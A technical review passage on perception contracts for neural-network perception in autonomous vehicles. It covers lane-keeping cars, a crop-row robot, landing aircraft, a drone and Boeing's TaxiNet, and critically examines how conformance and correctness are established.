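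For the invariant, they required that V = √(d² + ψ²), which combines the distance from the lane centre with the heading error, never grow. In the optimisation, the condition "x′ not in I" became V(m*(x′)) > V(m*(x)). Hsieh's doctoral thesis, *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2023), explains that this is convenient because a V that never grows provides invariants, so nobody has to pick one in advance.

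With images from all three road types, the computation took about 7 seconds a cell, or 271 seconds for the 40 cells of the coarsest grid, 617 seconds for 80 cells and 1,097 seconds for 160. With images of two-lane roads alone, it took 8 to 10 seconds a cell.

The main obstacle is the number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. One of the two flight systems that Li and colleagues studied has 12 dimensions. Dividing each into ten intervals would make 10¹² cells, and at 7 seconds per cell the computation would take more than 200,000 years. Hsieh and colleagues tried a partition that grows more slowly, with eight levels of V in each of the four quadrants of the plane, but it had the same weak spots as the grids.

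They measured coverage, the share of the network's test estimates that fell inside the ball for their cell. In the finest grid, coverage was above 90% in several cells. Finer cells raised coverage because a straight line fits the network's behaviour better over a short range, and because a small cell may leave out the worst state of the larger one. Coverage also rose when they tested only on two-lane roads, where LaneNet's estimates varied less.

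Hsieh and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the high coverage in some cells that the whole system is safe in those parts of the state space. Coverage of 90% leaves up to one estimate in ten outside the contract. A car that steers well also leaves the high-coverage cells within seconds and heads for the lane centre, where coverage was close to zero.

They also ran the loop with the contract in place of the network. At each step, the simulation drew a random estimate from M(x), using the coarsest grid, and passed it to the controller. Over 50 runs of 3 seconds, V followed nearly the same average course as in runs with LaneNet, and both differed from runs with perfect perception. The contract therefore resembles the network on average. The experiment is weak evidence about the worst case because the estimates were random rather than the most harmful in the set, and every run started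 between 0.6 and 0.9 m from the centre, pointing within 3° of the lane's direction.

### Failure near the lane centre

On every grid with the no-growth rule, coverage collapsed around the centre of the lane, where the car is safest. The simplified car shows the two ways this happens. The no-growth rule accepts estimates from 0 to 4d. If the network returns 0.9d on average, the safe radius at offset d is 0.9d. The smallest offset in a cell sets the cell's radius, so a cell that touches the centre line has a radius of zero, however narrow it is. If the network also adds a constant 5 cm, the ball for a car on the line is centred on an unsafe estimate, and the contract is empty.

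Hsieh and colleagues relate this to a known result in control theory. A controller whose feedback has a fixed resolution can bring a system close to its target but can't hold it exactly there. Near the target, the error must sometimes grow, so a rule that forbids all growth fails there.

In their 2021 version, Hsieh and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures of error, and the results are good evidence for this explanation. With |d| alone, the failing cells formed a strip along the centre line. With √(d² + ψ²), they formed a spot where the car is both centred and aligned. With |ψ + arctan(K·d/v)|, the size of the steering angle that the Stanley controller computes, they formed a diagonal band of states in which the car is off centre and heading back. Each time, coverage failed where the measure was at or near zero. The network was the same throughout, so the fault lay mainly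 in the requirement.

The diagonal band includes states where the rule is broken even with a perfect estimate. With the study's constants, a car 1.2 m from the centre line and heading back at 10.9° is at the controller's ideal angle, so the measure is zero. The controller keeps the wheels straight, and one step later the car is 5 cm closer to the line. The ideal angle there is 10.4°, so the measure has grown to about half a degree. For such states, Hsieh and colleagues recommend a stronger invariant that can be proved for the car with perfect perception.

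The soundness theorem requires conformance throughout the invariant, so the failure at the centre is a problem for the proof even though it may be harmless for the car. A car that keeps its lane well spends most of its time in these central cells.

### Repairing the contract with a barrier

In the 2022 paper, Hsieh and colleagues replaced the no-growth rule with a barrier, a level that V may never exceed. It plays the same role as the simplified car's 1.2 m limit. The level must be at least √(1.2² + (π/12)²), about 1.23, to include every starting state, and below 2.0 to exclude every state outside the lane. Hsieh and colleagues used 1.27.

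The study's constants explain why the failing cells around the centre disappeared. If a centred, aligned car receives an absurd estimate and turns its wheels to the limit of 0.61 radians (about 35°), it moves 16 cm sideways in one 0.1 s step and V rises to 0.18. No estimate can raise V past 1.27 in a single step from that state, so every estimate is safe there.

Far from the centre, the barrier is looser than the no-growth rule but still demanding. For a car 1.2 m out and pointing 15° further out, the correct steering angle is about 26° back towards the lane. The no-growth rule requires at least about 13.5°, and the barrier at least about 5.6°. If the car were estimated to be centred and aligned, the controller would steer straight on and violate both. Coverage stayed low after the repair in the corners of the grid, where the car is far out and heading further out. Hsieh and colleagues regard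 these as the truly unsafe states.

The barrier also gives a weaker guarantee. It allows a car that has come close to the centre to swerve anywhere inside the level set, whereas the no-growth rule keeps the car close. Li, Ji and colleagues later used a condition between these two, requiring V to fall only outside a target region. They state that their contracts strictly generalise the earlier ones based on invariants.

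At steep headings, the car can cross the barrier even with perfect perception. Hsieh and colleagues report a proof that it never does, but their argument that V does not grow assumes that the steering is below its limit. Take a car 0.75 m from the centre and pointing 58.7° outwards, so that V is 1.2697. The controller steers back as hard as it can, but the study's equations give a V of 1.2707 one step later, just over the barrier. Although this heading is far outside the 15° that the grid covers, the set needs an added limit on the heading to be an inductive invariant.

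### The crop-row robot

Hsieh and colleagues applied the same method to CropFollow, which steers a small robot between crop rows, beneath the leaves. A ResNet-18 network estimates the robot's heading and its distance from the middle of the row. The controller is a modified Stanley law that sets a turning rate instead of a steering angle. The rows are 0.76 m apart, and the robot moves at 1 m/s. The robot hits the plants if it strays more than 0.38 m from the middle, and at headings beyond 30° the network becomes so inaccurate that the robot may be unable to recover.

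The images came from five simulated fields, three with corn at different stages of growth and two with tobacco. The grids had from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20 cells and covered offsets up to 0.228 m and headings up to 30°. The pattern was nearly the same as for the car when using the Stanley controller's measure of error and the no-growth rule. Coverage failed in a diagonal band through the centre and in the corners where the robot is off centre and pointing outwards. Finer cells improved coverage.

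The method therefore carried over to another network, another vehicle and very different images. This is weaker evidence that it suits other kinds of control, because both vehicles follow a line using the same two percepts and variants of one steering law. Hsieh and colleagues report the barrier repair only for the car.

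## Fitting a contract to the errors a network actually makes

Hsieh and colleagues derive each ball from the safety requirement, so the ball is correct, but the derivation does not ensure that the network's errors fall inside it. In some cells the ball excludes many harmless estimates. Astorga and colleagues turn the observed errors into a condition that the contract has to meet.

### The synthesis problem

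The starting point is a controller, a model of its environment and an invariant that holds under perfect perception. Astorga and colleagues add a finite set of images with known ground truths and run the network on each, which gives pairs of a ground truth gt and an estimate gte. Gurobi labels a pair positive if the estimate preserves the invariant from every state with that ground truth, and negative otherwise. The task is to find a predicate PC, in a simple logic, with two properties:

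- PC(gt, gte) is true for every positive pair in the sample.
- Every pair that satisfies PC preserves the invariant.

A list of the positive pairs has both properties, but it is useless because a new image almost never produces exactly the same numbers. The logic has to be too coarse to list individual points, so that a formula that covers the sample also covers the space between its points. Astorga and colleagues use nested if-then-else conditions that compare a quantity with a constant. They doubt that a person could write such a formula by hand from a network's errors on thousands of images.

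They tried two sets of quantities. The first contains the errors in distance and heading, and the sums and differences of the two errors. The second contains the true and estimated distance and heading, and signed sums of these four numbers.

The smaller set may contain no contract for the simplified car. With the 1.2 m limit, an error of −1.3 m is safe at an offset of 0.9 m, because the next offset is 1.1 m, but unsafe at 1.2 m, because the next offset is 1.25 m. A formula about errors alone can't accept one and reject the other, so if the sample contains the safe pair, no contract of this kind exists for a region that includes both offsets.

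### How Perceptor searches

Perceptor, the program that Astorga and colleagues wrote, alternates between a learner and a solver.

1. The learner builds a decision tree that classifies every labelled pair correctly. Ordinary tree-learning programs stop when a branch is mostly right, but this one continues until each branch contains only positive or only negative pairs.
2. Gurobi searches for a pair that the tree accepts and that breaks the invariant.
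3. Z3, another solver, rechecks what Gurobi returns, because rounding can make Gurobi return a pair that the tree already rejects.
4. Perceptor labels each true counterexample negative, adds it to the sample and returns to step 1. If there is none, it outputs the tree, with the reservation about strict proof described earlier.

In one example, the simplified car is between 0.9 and 1.2 m from the centre, where the network's sampled errors range from −0.2 to 0.1 m. At first there are no negative pairs, so the tree accepts everything. Gurobi returns a car at 1.2 m with an error of −2.6 m, which would put it at 1.9 m next. The learner adds a cut at −1.4 m, halfway between this error and the nearest sampled one. Gurobi then finds that an error of −1.3 m at 1.2 m is still unsafe, so the learner moves the cut to −0.75 m. Gurobi also returns a car at 0.9 m with an error of 4.1 m, which would cross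 the lane to −1.6 m, so the learner adds a cut at 2.1 m. Gurobi now finds no more unsafe pairs, and the contract accepts errors between −0.75 and 2.1 m.

The loosest fixed band for this region runs from −1.2 to 3.3 m. The learned band is narrower because its edges depend on which counterexamples Gurobi happened to return. It is correct and contains the sample, which are the loop's only two requirements.

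### Reading a learned contract

In full, the learned contract described earlier, for a car 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the centre line that points back towards it, is:

if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163
then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415
else θ + ψ < 0.132

Here y and θ are the car's true position and heading, and d and ψ are the network's estimates of −y and −θ. A perfect estimate makes y + d and θ + ψ zero, so it reaches the last line and passes.

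Suppose the car is 1.0 m from the line, points back at 0.13 radians, and the network gets the heading right but puts the car 0.3 m too close. The first sum is 0.3, so the second line applies. Since y + θ − ψ is 0.74, the contract rejects the estimate. For a car at 1.2 m with the same heading and the same error, y + θ − ψ is 0.94, and the contract accepts the estimate. Both estimates are harmless, because the controller keeps driving the car towards the line. The threshold of 0.859 happened to separate the labelled pairs and doesn't mark the point where danger starts.

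The contract must be one for the relaxed invariant, which lets V grow while it is below the threshold ρ. A car at 0.6 m that points back at 0.105 radians may receive an estimate of 0.57 m and 0.236 radians. The controller then steers slightly outwards, and at 2.8 m/s V rises from 0.609 to 0.613 under the study's equations. The strict no-growth rule would forbid this increase.

A ball with a centre and a radius is easier to explain to an engineer than this tree. Astorga and colleagues call their contracts interpretable, which is fair for a contract with three inequalities, but some of their trees have eleven paths.

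### What Perceptor learned

The training data for the lane-keeping car were 24,144 simulated images with their ground truths, drawn uniformly over the positions, headings, road types and two lighting conditions of the earlier study. Astorga and colleagues split them among 40 regions. In the table, a region is clean if every training image in it led to a harmless estimate, and mixed otherwise. In a mixed region the contract has to include only the harmless estimates.

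| Speed and threshold | Quantities | Clean regions | Mixed regions | Mean time per clean region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m/s, ρ = 0 | errors | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 | 577 s |
| 2.8 m/s, ρ = 0 | all values | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 | 1,035 s |
| 2.8 m/s, ρ = 1 | errors | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 72 s |
| 2.8 m/s, ρ = 1 | all values | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 97 s |
| 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, ρ = 1 | errors | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 252 s |
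| 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, ρ = 1 | all values | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 321 s |

Perceptor found 209 of 240 contracts across the six set-ups. The paper's text reports success on all 30 clean regions for the fourth row, but its table gives 26, which is consistent with the total of 33 of 40 in a later comparison.

Relaxing the invariant helped most. Besides adding the eight clean regions described earlier, it cut the average search in clean regions by a factor of eight to eleven. The four values did better over a range of speeds than at a single speed, which is odd because an estimate has to be safe at more speeds to count as harmless. The paper does not explain this, but the labels change with the speed range, so the two rows are different learning problems.

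For the crop-row robot, with 7,733 pairs, the errors alone and the four values each gave contracts in all 14 clean regions. In the 11 mixed regions, the errors alone gave 4 contracts and the four values gave all 11, as one would expect if the same error is harmless in one part of a region and harmful in another. Using the four values was slow, taking about 18 minutes for an average mixed region.

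### Test runs and the comparison with balls

To test whether the contracts held for new images, Astorga and colleagues simulated 800 runs of the car, each lasting 20 seconds and giving at least 400 pairs. The "precision" they report is classification accuracy, the share of pairs that the contract correctly sorts into harmless and harmful. In the 2022 paper by Hsieh and colleagues, precision means the share of the network's estimates that fall inside the contract, called coverage in the previous section. A harmful error by the network lowers coverage but doesn't lower accuracy if the contract rejects it, so a contract can have 100% accuracy even when the network is bad.

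With ρ = 1, accuracy in clean regions was 99.9% both with errors and with all four values. In mixed regions it was 79.6% with errors and 88.6% with all four values. Under the strict invariant, accuracy was about 91% in every case except with all four values in mixed regions, where it was 53.6%.

Because a correct contract accepts no harmful estimate, nearly every misclassified pair must be a harmless estimate that the contract rejected. Even at 99.9% accuracy, about one estimate in a thousand therefore lies outside the contract. With 400 estimates per run, that is a violation every two or three runs, but the soundness theorem assumes there are none.

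Astorga and colleagues also ran the 2022 method on the same kind of data, with a constant speed and ρ = 1.

| | Perceptor, errors | Perceptor, all values | Balls of Hsieh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Mean time per region | 94 s | 98 s | 5 s |
| Harmless training estimates included, clean regions | 100% | 99.98% | 94.7% |
| Harmless training estimates included, mixed regions | 100% | 100% | 50.9% |
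| Accuracy on test images, clean regions | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Accuracy on test images, mixed regions | 96.4% | 96.6% | 56.8% |

Perceptor must include the training estimates, so the rows on test images are better evidence. They show a large gain in mixed regions. The worst ball included none of the harmless training estimates, probably because its centre was unsafe, which made the contract empty. Perceptor produced nothing for two regions in one version and seven in the other, so if the averages leave those regions out, they slightly overstate its performance.

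A better fit can't fix the mixed regions. Astorga and colleagues state that the lane-keeping system is not safe with its present network. When the car is at the edge of the lane and faces outwards, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives the car off the road. A correct contract has to exclude those estimates, but the network will keep producing them. An engineer can retrain the network, or find out whether the harmful estimates come only from certain conditions and, if so, forbid operation in them.

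### Shrinking the conditions until the proof succeeds

The lane-keeping studies fixed the environment conditions in advance. Li and colleagues' 2023 algorithm, DaRePC (data and requirement guided perception contracts), searches for them instead. It takes a safety requirement R, a set of starting states X₀ and a wide range of conditions E₀, including one nominal condition under which at least one run is known to be safe. It looks for a smaller range Ẽ and a contract M such that the perception module conforms to M throughout Ẽ and the system meets R with any estimate in M. If it can't find them, it looks for starting states from which the system fails.

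A subroutine called LearnContract fits M to data. As in the 2022 method, M(x) is a ball around a centre, but here the radius also depends on the state, and it comes from the errors instead of the safety requirement.

1. Choose a target share pr of estimates that the ball should contain, a margin ε and a failure probability δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of samples, n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).
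2. Draw n pairs of a state and a condition from a chosen distribution D, make the images and run the perception module.
3. Fit the centre M_c(x) to the estimates by regression.
4. Compute each estimate's distance from its centre, and fit a radius M_r(x) that contains a share pr + ε of these distances.

The fourth step uses quantile regression, which penalises a radius that is too small more heavily than one that is too large. When the target share is 91%, it penalises a sample 1 m outside the ball about ten times as much as a sample 1 m inside, so the fitted radius grows until 91% of the samples are inside.

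The order of work is the reverse of the earlier one. Mitra and colleagues describe the lane-keeping contracts as always correct and as conformant as possible. LearnContract makes the contract conformant, up to the chosen share, and leaves correctness to be checked. DaRePC does this as follows:

1. Set Ẽ to the whole range E₀, learn a contract for it, and put X₀ in a queue.
2. Take a set of starting states from the queue. With the reachability tool Verse, compute an outer bound on the states the system can reach at each time if every estimate may be any point in M(x).
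3. If the bound lies entirely outside R at some time, stop and return this starting set as a counterexample.
4. If the bound lies partly outside R, split the starting set in two and put both halves in the queue. Shrink Ẽ towards the nominal condition and learn a new contract.
5. If the bound stays inside R, drop this starting set and go back to step 2.
6. When the queue is empty, return M and Ẽ.

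Splitting the starting set gives a tighter bound for each smaller set, and shrinking the set of conditions leaves fewer kinds of error, so the balls are smaller. In the landing study, the shrinking step removes conditions in which the estimates were far from the truth, regardless of the errors' effect, so it can discard conditions that would have been safe.

Li and colleagues prove that DaRePC always stops with a contract or a counterexample if conformance is full, the contract converges to the module's actual output as Ẽ shrinks to the nominal condition, the reachability bounds converge likewise, and the system meets or breaks R by some margin. DaRePC never rechecks a starting set that passed in step 5, although the contract may change afterwards, so its result covers all of X₀ only if each new ball lies inside the old one. Regression doesn't guarantee this, but Li and colleagues found that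 the contracts for the landing data were nested after zero, three and six rounds of shrinking.

### The landing aircraft

The first test was a simulated aircraft approaching a runway along a 3° slope at 10 m/s, starting 2.3 km away at a height of 120 m. In its perception module, a U-Net neural network finds certain points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position, yaw and pitch from those points' known locations on the ground. The aircraft must stay within a sequence of shrinking boxes around the approach path. If it leaves them, it has to abandon the landing and try again, which is expensive.

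Li and colleagues varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 (nominal value 1.0) and the angle of a spotlight representing the sun from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (nominal value 0). They required 90% conformance with ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, which takes about 34,500 samples, and used 40,000.

For a starting box 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high, DaRePC succeeded after 12 rounds, with 92.4% of the samples inside the contract. The set of conditions it kept has an irregular shape. It removed much of the range where the ambient light was below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed nearly nominal light, from 0.95 to 1.1, where the sun's angle was between 0.25 and 0.4 radians (14° to 23°), because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. The system worked at the same sun angles when the ambient light was only 0.4 to 0.6, since the sun made up for the missing light. Varying the ambient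 light and the sun's angle one at a time, with the other held at its nominal value, would have revealed the glare but wrongly excluded these dim cases.

The simulation results were consistent with the split. The 30 safe landings described earlier took place in the permitted conditions, though one left the bound that Verse had computed, which can happen only if some estimates were outside the contract. In the removed conditions, 8 of 10 runs failed, and the two successes suggest that somewhat too many conditions were removed. Both samples are small, and 30 successes out of 30 are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

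Li and colleagues also tried a larger starting box, 30 m long and 40 m high, which contains the smaller one. After five splits and eight rounds of shrinking, DaRePC returned part of it as a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from that part failed. DaRePC stops at the first such part, so landings from the rest of the box may still succeed. The result also doesn't identify the cause of the failures, because DaRePC could return the same output if the controller could not land from there even with perfect perception.

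### The drone and the gates

The second system was a small quadrotor that flies through a series of gates in a laboratory. Li and colleagues modelled the room as a neural radiance field, which is trained on photographs and can render a realistic view from any position, and added adjustable fog and light. The drone has 12 state variables. Its onboard sensors measure roll and pitch, and a particle filter estimates position and yaw from the camera. The filter keeps many guesses of the drone's position, moves them with the dynamics model, and gives more weight to those that match the current image.

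A particle filter's estimate depends on earlier images as well as the current one, so it can vary with the route the drone took to a given state. The contract maps each state to a set of estimates and can't represent this dependence. Li and colleagues therefore sample along the reference path, where the drone will have much the same history as in flight. This is sensible, but it makes the contract specific to one course.

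Because the filter was very sensitive, they lowered the target to 70% conformance, with ε = 2%, δ = 1% and about 5,756 samples. The starting set was only 0.02 units wide in each position coordinate. After 23 rounds, DaRePC found a contract that contained 72.4% of the samples, and a permitted range that is roughly a ball around clear, bright conditions. All 20 simulated flights within the range passed through the gates, and 19 of 20 outside it failed. In the 20 flights within the range, 93.6% of the estimates lay inside the contract.

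Conformance rose from 72.4% to 93.6% because the sampled states and conditions changed, while the contract and filter stayed the same. A conformance figure therefore means little without the distribution it was measured on. The 70% target also matters more than the successful flights suggest, because the safety proof for this drone leaves out up to three in ten estimates.

### Lyapunov perception contracts

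DaRePC follows the system from particular starting states for a limited time. In 2025, Li and colleagues replaced that calculation with a Lyapunov function, which covers a whole region of states and has no time limit. They model the system in continuous time, as ẋ = f(x, o(x, e)), where f now includes the controller and o is the camera with the perception module. Given a target set X* and a candidate function V, a map M is a Lyapunov perception contract for the conditions E if it satisfies:

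- Conformance: o(x, e) is in M(x) for every state x and every condition e in E.
- Correctness: V is a Lyapunov function for the system in which any estimate in M(x) may replace o(x, e).

Correctness requires that V fall outside the target whatever permitted estimate the controller receives:

∇V(x) · f(x, z) ≤ −W(x) for every z in M(x)

The left side is the rate of change of V. If both conditions hold, the real system converges to X*. The designer can usually take V from the proof that assumes perfect perception, at least as a first guess.

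The DaReLPC algorithm uses the same regression steps to learn a contract for the whole range of conditions, then checks the Lyapunov condition. If the check fails, it shrinks the range and starts again. It doesn't split starting states, because the Lyapunov condition concerns all states in the region at once.

The check uses CROWN, a tool written for neural network verification. The program divides the region into a fine grid. In each cell, CROWN bounds the nonlinear parts of the formula for the rate above and below with linear functions. This gives a linear upper bound on the rate, whose maximum over the cell is easy to compute. That maximum is never less than the true maximum of the rate, so if it is negative, the whole cell passes. The check fails if the computed maximum is zero or more in any cell outside the target.

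A continuous version of the simplified car shows why the grid has to be fine. Let the offset d change at the rate −½z, where the estimate z is off by at most 0.4 m, and let V = ½d². In the worst case, V changes at the rate −½(d² − 0.4d), which is negative for every d above 0.4 m. Suppose we bound the two terms separately, which is cruder than CROWN. In a cell from 0.45 to 0.6 m, d² is at least 0.2025 and 0.4d is at most 0.24, so the bound is about +0.02 and the cell fails, although V falls everywhere in it. If the cell is split into three cells of 5 cm, they all pass. A loose bound can't make an unsafe system pass, but it can leave the system with fewer permitted conditions, because DaReLPC shrinks the range after any failure.

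The test case was again the landing aircraft, with different equations and a module that estimates only the position, since gyroscopes measure the orientation. The target is V ≤ 6.48, which for an aligned aircraft means within 3.6 m of the reference path, a limit that Li and colleagues attribute to the US aviation regulator. They used images from Gazebo simulations, with the same ranges of light and sun angle as before, and Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. In the Google Earth views they varied the light from 0.6 to 1 and the snow from 0 to 0.4, with full light and no snow as the nominal condition. For both sources DaReLPC found a contract and a range of conditions in which V passes the check, and again the ranges were not convex. The Google Earth test is more valuable because the pictures show real airports, but it still varies only two numbers, for light and snow, so it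 does not cover worn paint or a parked vehicle on the runway.

The proof does not guarantee that the aircraft reaches the target during a single landing. Li and colleagues set W to 0.001 outside the target. For an aligned aircraft 10 m off the path, V is 50 and would take about 12 hours to fall to 6.48 at the guaranteed rate, while the approach takes less than four minutes. The condition does guarantee that V doesn't grow during the approach, so the aircraft stays within 10 m of the path. The controller surely corrects much faster than the guaranteed rate, and a proof with a larger W could establish that if the contract is tight enough.

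### Conformance in the definition and in the algorithm

The 2025 definition requires conformance for every state and every permitted condition. LearnContract guarantees only that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, a state and a condition drawn at random from D give an estimate inside M(x) with probability at least pr. Li and colleagues nevertheless state as a theorem that the output of DaReLPC is a Lyapunov perception contract in the sense of the definition. The CROWN check establishes correctness on the region of interest, but sampling does not establish conformance for every state and permitted condition.

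The difference matters because the estimates that violate the contract need not be spread evenly. A module could conform in 90% of all draws and still fail in every image taken at one sun angle, if that angle makes up less than a tenth of D. Every estimate an aircraft received while landing at that angle would then violate the contract, so the theorem would not apply to the landing, even if the angle fell within the range labeled safe. Shrinking the range to remove conditions with large errors makes this less likely, but only if those errors appear in the samples.

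Raising pr does not close the gap, because even a ball that contains every sample may miss the next one. A higher pr lets the proof cover more of the network's behaviour, but the larger balls make the Lyapunov condition harder to meet. The range of conditions in which the system may operate therefore shrinks, perhaps to little more than the nominal condition.

The sampled probability needs some care because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a contract fixed before sampling, whereas LearnContract fits the contract to the same samples it then counts. Fresh samples would remove this problem, but the probability would still hold only for D. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that their results make sense only if the distribution in operation is the one they sampled.

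Miao and colleagues (2026) write that contracts built from data can rigorously prove that a car stays in its lane, but this holds only if the network conforms to the contract. In the landing study, an average of about 14 estimates per landing fell outside the contract. If they were spread at all evenly, the theorem covered few of the 30 landings, though all 30 were safe. An aircraft can evidently land safely despite some bad estimates when good ones follow, but a contract that applies to each estimate separately cannot account for how many errors occur or whether they are scattered or consecutive.

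## Contracts on sequences of outputs and on error rates

Some contracts specify which sequences of estimates are safe, so they can allow an error that the next estimate corrects. Others specify how often each error occurs, and yield a probability of failure instead of a proof that failure is impossible. Much of the published work on both kinds concerns the same aircraft.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

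Boeing built an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of an airport taxiway. Its perception module is TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network that takes a 360 × 200 colour image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its heading relative to the line in degrees. Boeing's safety requirements are that the aircraft stay within 8 m of the line and that its heading stay within 35° of the line's direction.

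In their 2023 work on assumptions, Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the continuous controller and dynamics with a small discrete model. The position is left, centre or right, and the centre band reaches 2.7 m to each side of the line. The heading is left, straight or right, and "straight" means within about 11.7° of the line. At each step the controller goes straight, turns left or turns right, with these effects:

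- A straight aircraft that turns left moves one band to the left and then points left.
- An aircraft that points left and goes straight moves one more band to the left.
- An aircraft that points left and turns right stays in its band and points straight again.
- An aircraft that points left and turns left exceeds 35°.

The rules for the right mirror those for the left. An aircraft that moves outwards from an outer band leaves the taxiway. With perfect perception, the model checker LTSA finds no run that breaks either requirement.

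Nine estimates are possible, but there are only three commands, so many errors do not change the command. For example, the controller goes straight whether the estimate is "centred and straight", "left of the line and pointing right" or "right of the line and pointing left".

### Computing the weakest assumption

The weakest assumption is the least restrictive condition on the perception module under which the rest of the system is safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute it from the discrete model alone.

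A smaller model illustrates this. An aircraft starts at the centre of a taxiway and can be at the centre, halfway to one edge, or at that edge. The perception module returns "centred" or "off-centre". After "off-centre", the controller steers back, which always returns the aircraft to the centre. After "centred", it goes straight, and a crosswind either leaves the aircraft where it is or pushes it one position outwards. A push from the edge takes it off the taxiway. The algorithm has six steps.

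1. Combine the model with the negation of the safety property. This adds an error state, which the aircraft enters when it leaves the taxiway.
2. Hide every event except the estimates. The commands, the gusts and the true places still occur, but they no longer carry a label.
3. Propagate the error backwards. If the estimate at the edge is "centred", the command and the gust follow before the next estimate, so no perception module can prevent the error any more. The algorithm therefore counts the moment after that estimate as an error already.
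4. Determinise, which means replacing single places with the set of places the aircraft could be in after a given sequence of estimates. At the start the set is {centre}. After one "centred" it is {centre, middle}, and after two it is {centre, middle, edge}. After three it includes the error, and the algorithm counts any such set as an error. An "off-centre" always leads back to {centre}.
5. Complete the model. If some estimate can't occur in some state, add a move to a sink state from which everything is allowed, because behaviour that never occurs needs no restriction. In this example nothing is missing.
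6. Remove the error state and all moves into it.

Three states remain, and together they express one rule: the module must never return "centred" three times in a row.

The resulting assumption is the weakest that guarantees safety, meaning that it excludes no component that would have been safe. Let M be the controller with the dynamics, and N any component that supplies the estimates. M and N together are safe if and only if N satisfies the assumption. If N never produces a forbidden sequence, M never reaches the error state. Conversely, the algorithm forbids a sequence only when some run of M with exactly those estimates ends in the error state, so if N can produce that sequence, the system is unsafe.

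### Why a monitor without the ground truth is stricter

The rule against three "centred" estimates in a row is too strict. In still air the aircraft stays at the centre, so a perfect network returns "centred" every time and breaks the rule at the third step.

This happens because step 2 hid the true places. Without them, N stands for a component whose estimates are unrelated to where the aircraft is, and three "centred" estimates from such a component are dangerous. A camera's estimates are related to where the aircraft is. If the true places stay visible, step 4 no longer has to merge them, and the assumption forbids only the estimate "centred" when the aircraft is at the edge. In step 3 the algorithm then also propagates errors backwards across the announcements of true places, because the perception module can only read these announcements and can't block them.

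Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that hiding more events can shrink the set of permitted sequences but never enlarge it. The set can become empty, in which case no rule about estimates alone makes the system safe. But a runtime monitor, which checks a condition during operation and triggers a fallback when the condition fails, usually has only the estimates.

With the places visible, the assumption looks like an ordinary perception contract that forbids "centred" at the edge. But a perception contract covers every state under every environment condition, so a network that misreads the edge in glare violates it. The weakest assumption covers only the sequences that can occur. Suppose that glare never lasts longer than one step. The aircraft reaches the edge only if glare causes a wrong "centred" in the middle, so the glare has ended by the time it gets there and the estimate at the edge is correct.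 This network satisfies the assumption, although it would fail a test on pictures of the edge in glare.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also turn the assumption into rules that can be tested on single images. They prove that a module that obeys all of these rules also satisfies the assumption. For example, when a TaxiNet aircraft is in the right band and points right, the acceptable estimates are right and pointing right, right and straight, or centred and pointing right. All three lead to a left turn, the only command that avoids an error in that state. Boeing uses the rules to help write requirements for the network.

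### Assumptions for TaxiNet

For TaxiNet, the assumption on estimates alone has 7 states, while the model of the controller and dynamics has 99. The gap widens with finer position bands. With 101 bands, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. Computing that assumption took 82 seconds on a laptop.

All seven sizes that Păsăreanu and colleagues report equal 3b − 2, where b is the number of bands. The aircraft can also safely reach exactly 3b − 2 of the 3b combinations of position and heading, because it can't arrive in the leftmost band pointing right or in the rightmost band pointing left. The monitor therefore works by dead reckoning. The model has a known starting point and no wind, so the past estimates determine the past commands, which determine the true state.

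In this model, therefore, a monitor without the ground truth does as well as one with it. On a real taxiway, a gust or a slipping wheel would make the calculated position wrong, and the monitor could permit a fatal estimate. The model would have to include gusts to cover them, which would make the monitor stricter, as in the small example.

To find out how often the monitor would stop the aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues combined it with error rates measured for TaxiNet on 11,108 images. The probability of a violation approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. With the rates printed in their model, an aircraft that starts centred and straight breaks the assumption after 15 steps on average. The monitor in this model stops the aircraft only when the next move could no longer be safe, so these stops aren't false alarms. TaxiNet is not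 accurate enough for a worst-case guarantee over a run of any length.

### Replacing the network with a table of error rates

The same error rates can serve as a contract if they are used as a requirement on perception. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a random choice of estimate. For each true state s, a function α(s) gives the probability of each possible estimate. They call this a probabilistic abstraction of perception.

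The probabilities come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often test images with each true value led to each estimate. This is the matrix for the heading, with each row's share in brackets:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
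| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

The network recognises a left heading far more reliably than a right one, which may be due to the position of the camera.

A second matrix, for position, has five bands here instead of three. When the aircraft is centred, the network places it at the centre with probability 0.842, to the right with 0.148 and to the left with 0.010. The probability that a centred, straight aircraft goes straight follows by adding the cases that lead to that command:

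- Both estimates are correct: 0.842 × 0.675 = 0.568.
- The network places the aircraft to the right and pointing left: 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.045.
- The network places it to the left and pointing right: 0.010 × 0.021 = 0.0002.

The total is 0.614. The aircraft turns right with probability 0.266 and left with probability 0.121, although it should do neither. After a right turn, it is one band to the right and points right. From there it turns back with probability 0.764, continues outwards with probability 0.199, and turns right again with probability 0.037, which takes its heading past 35°.

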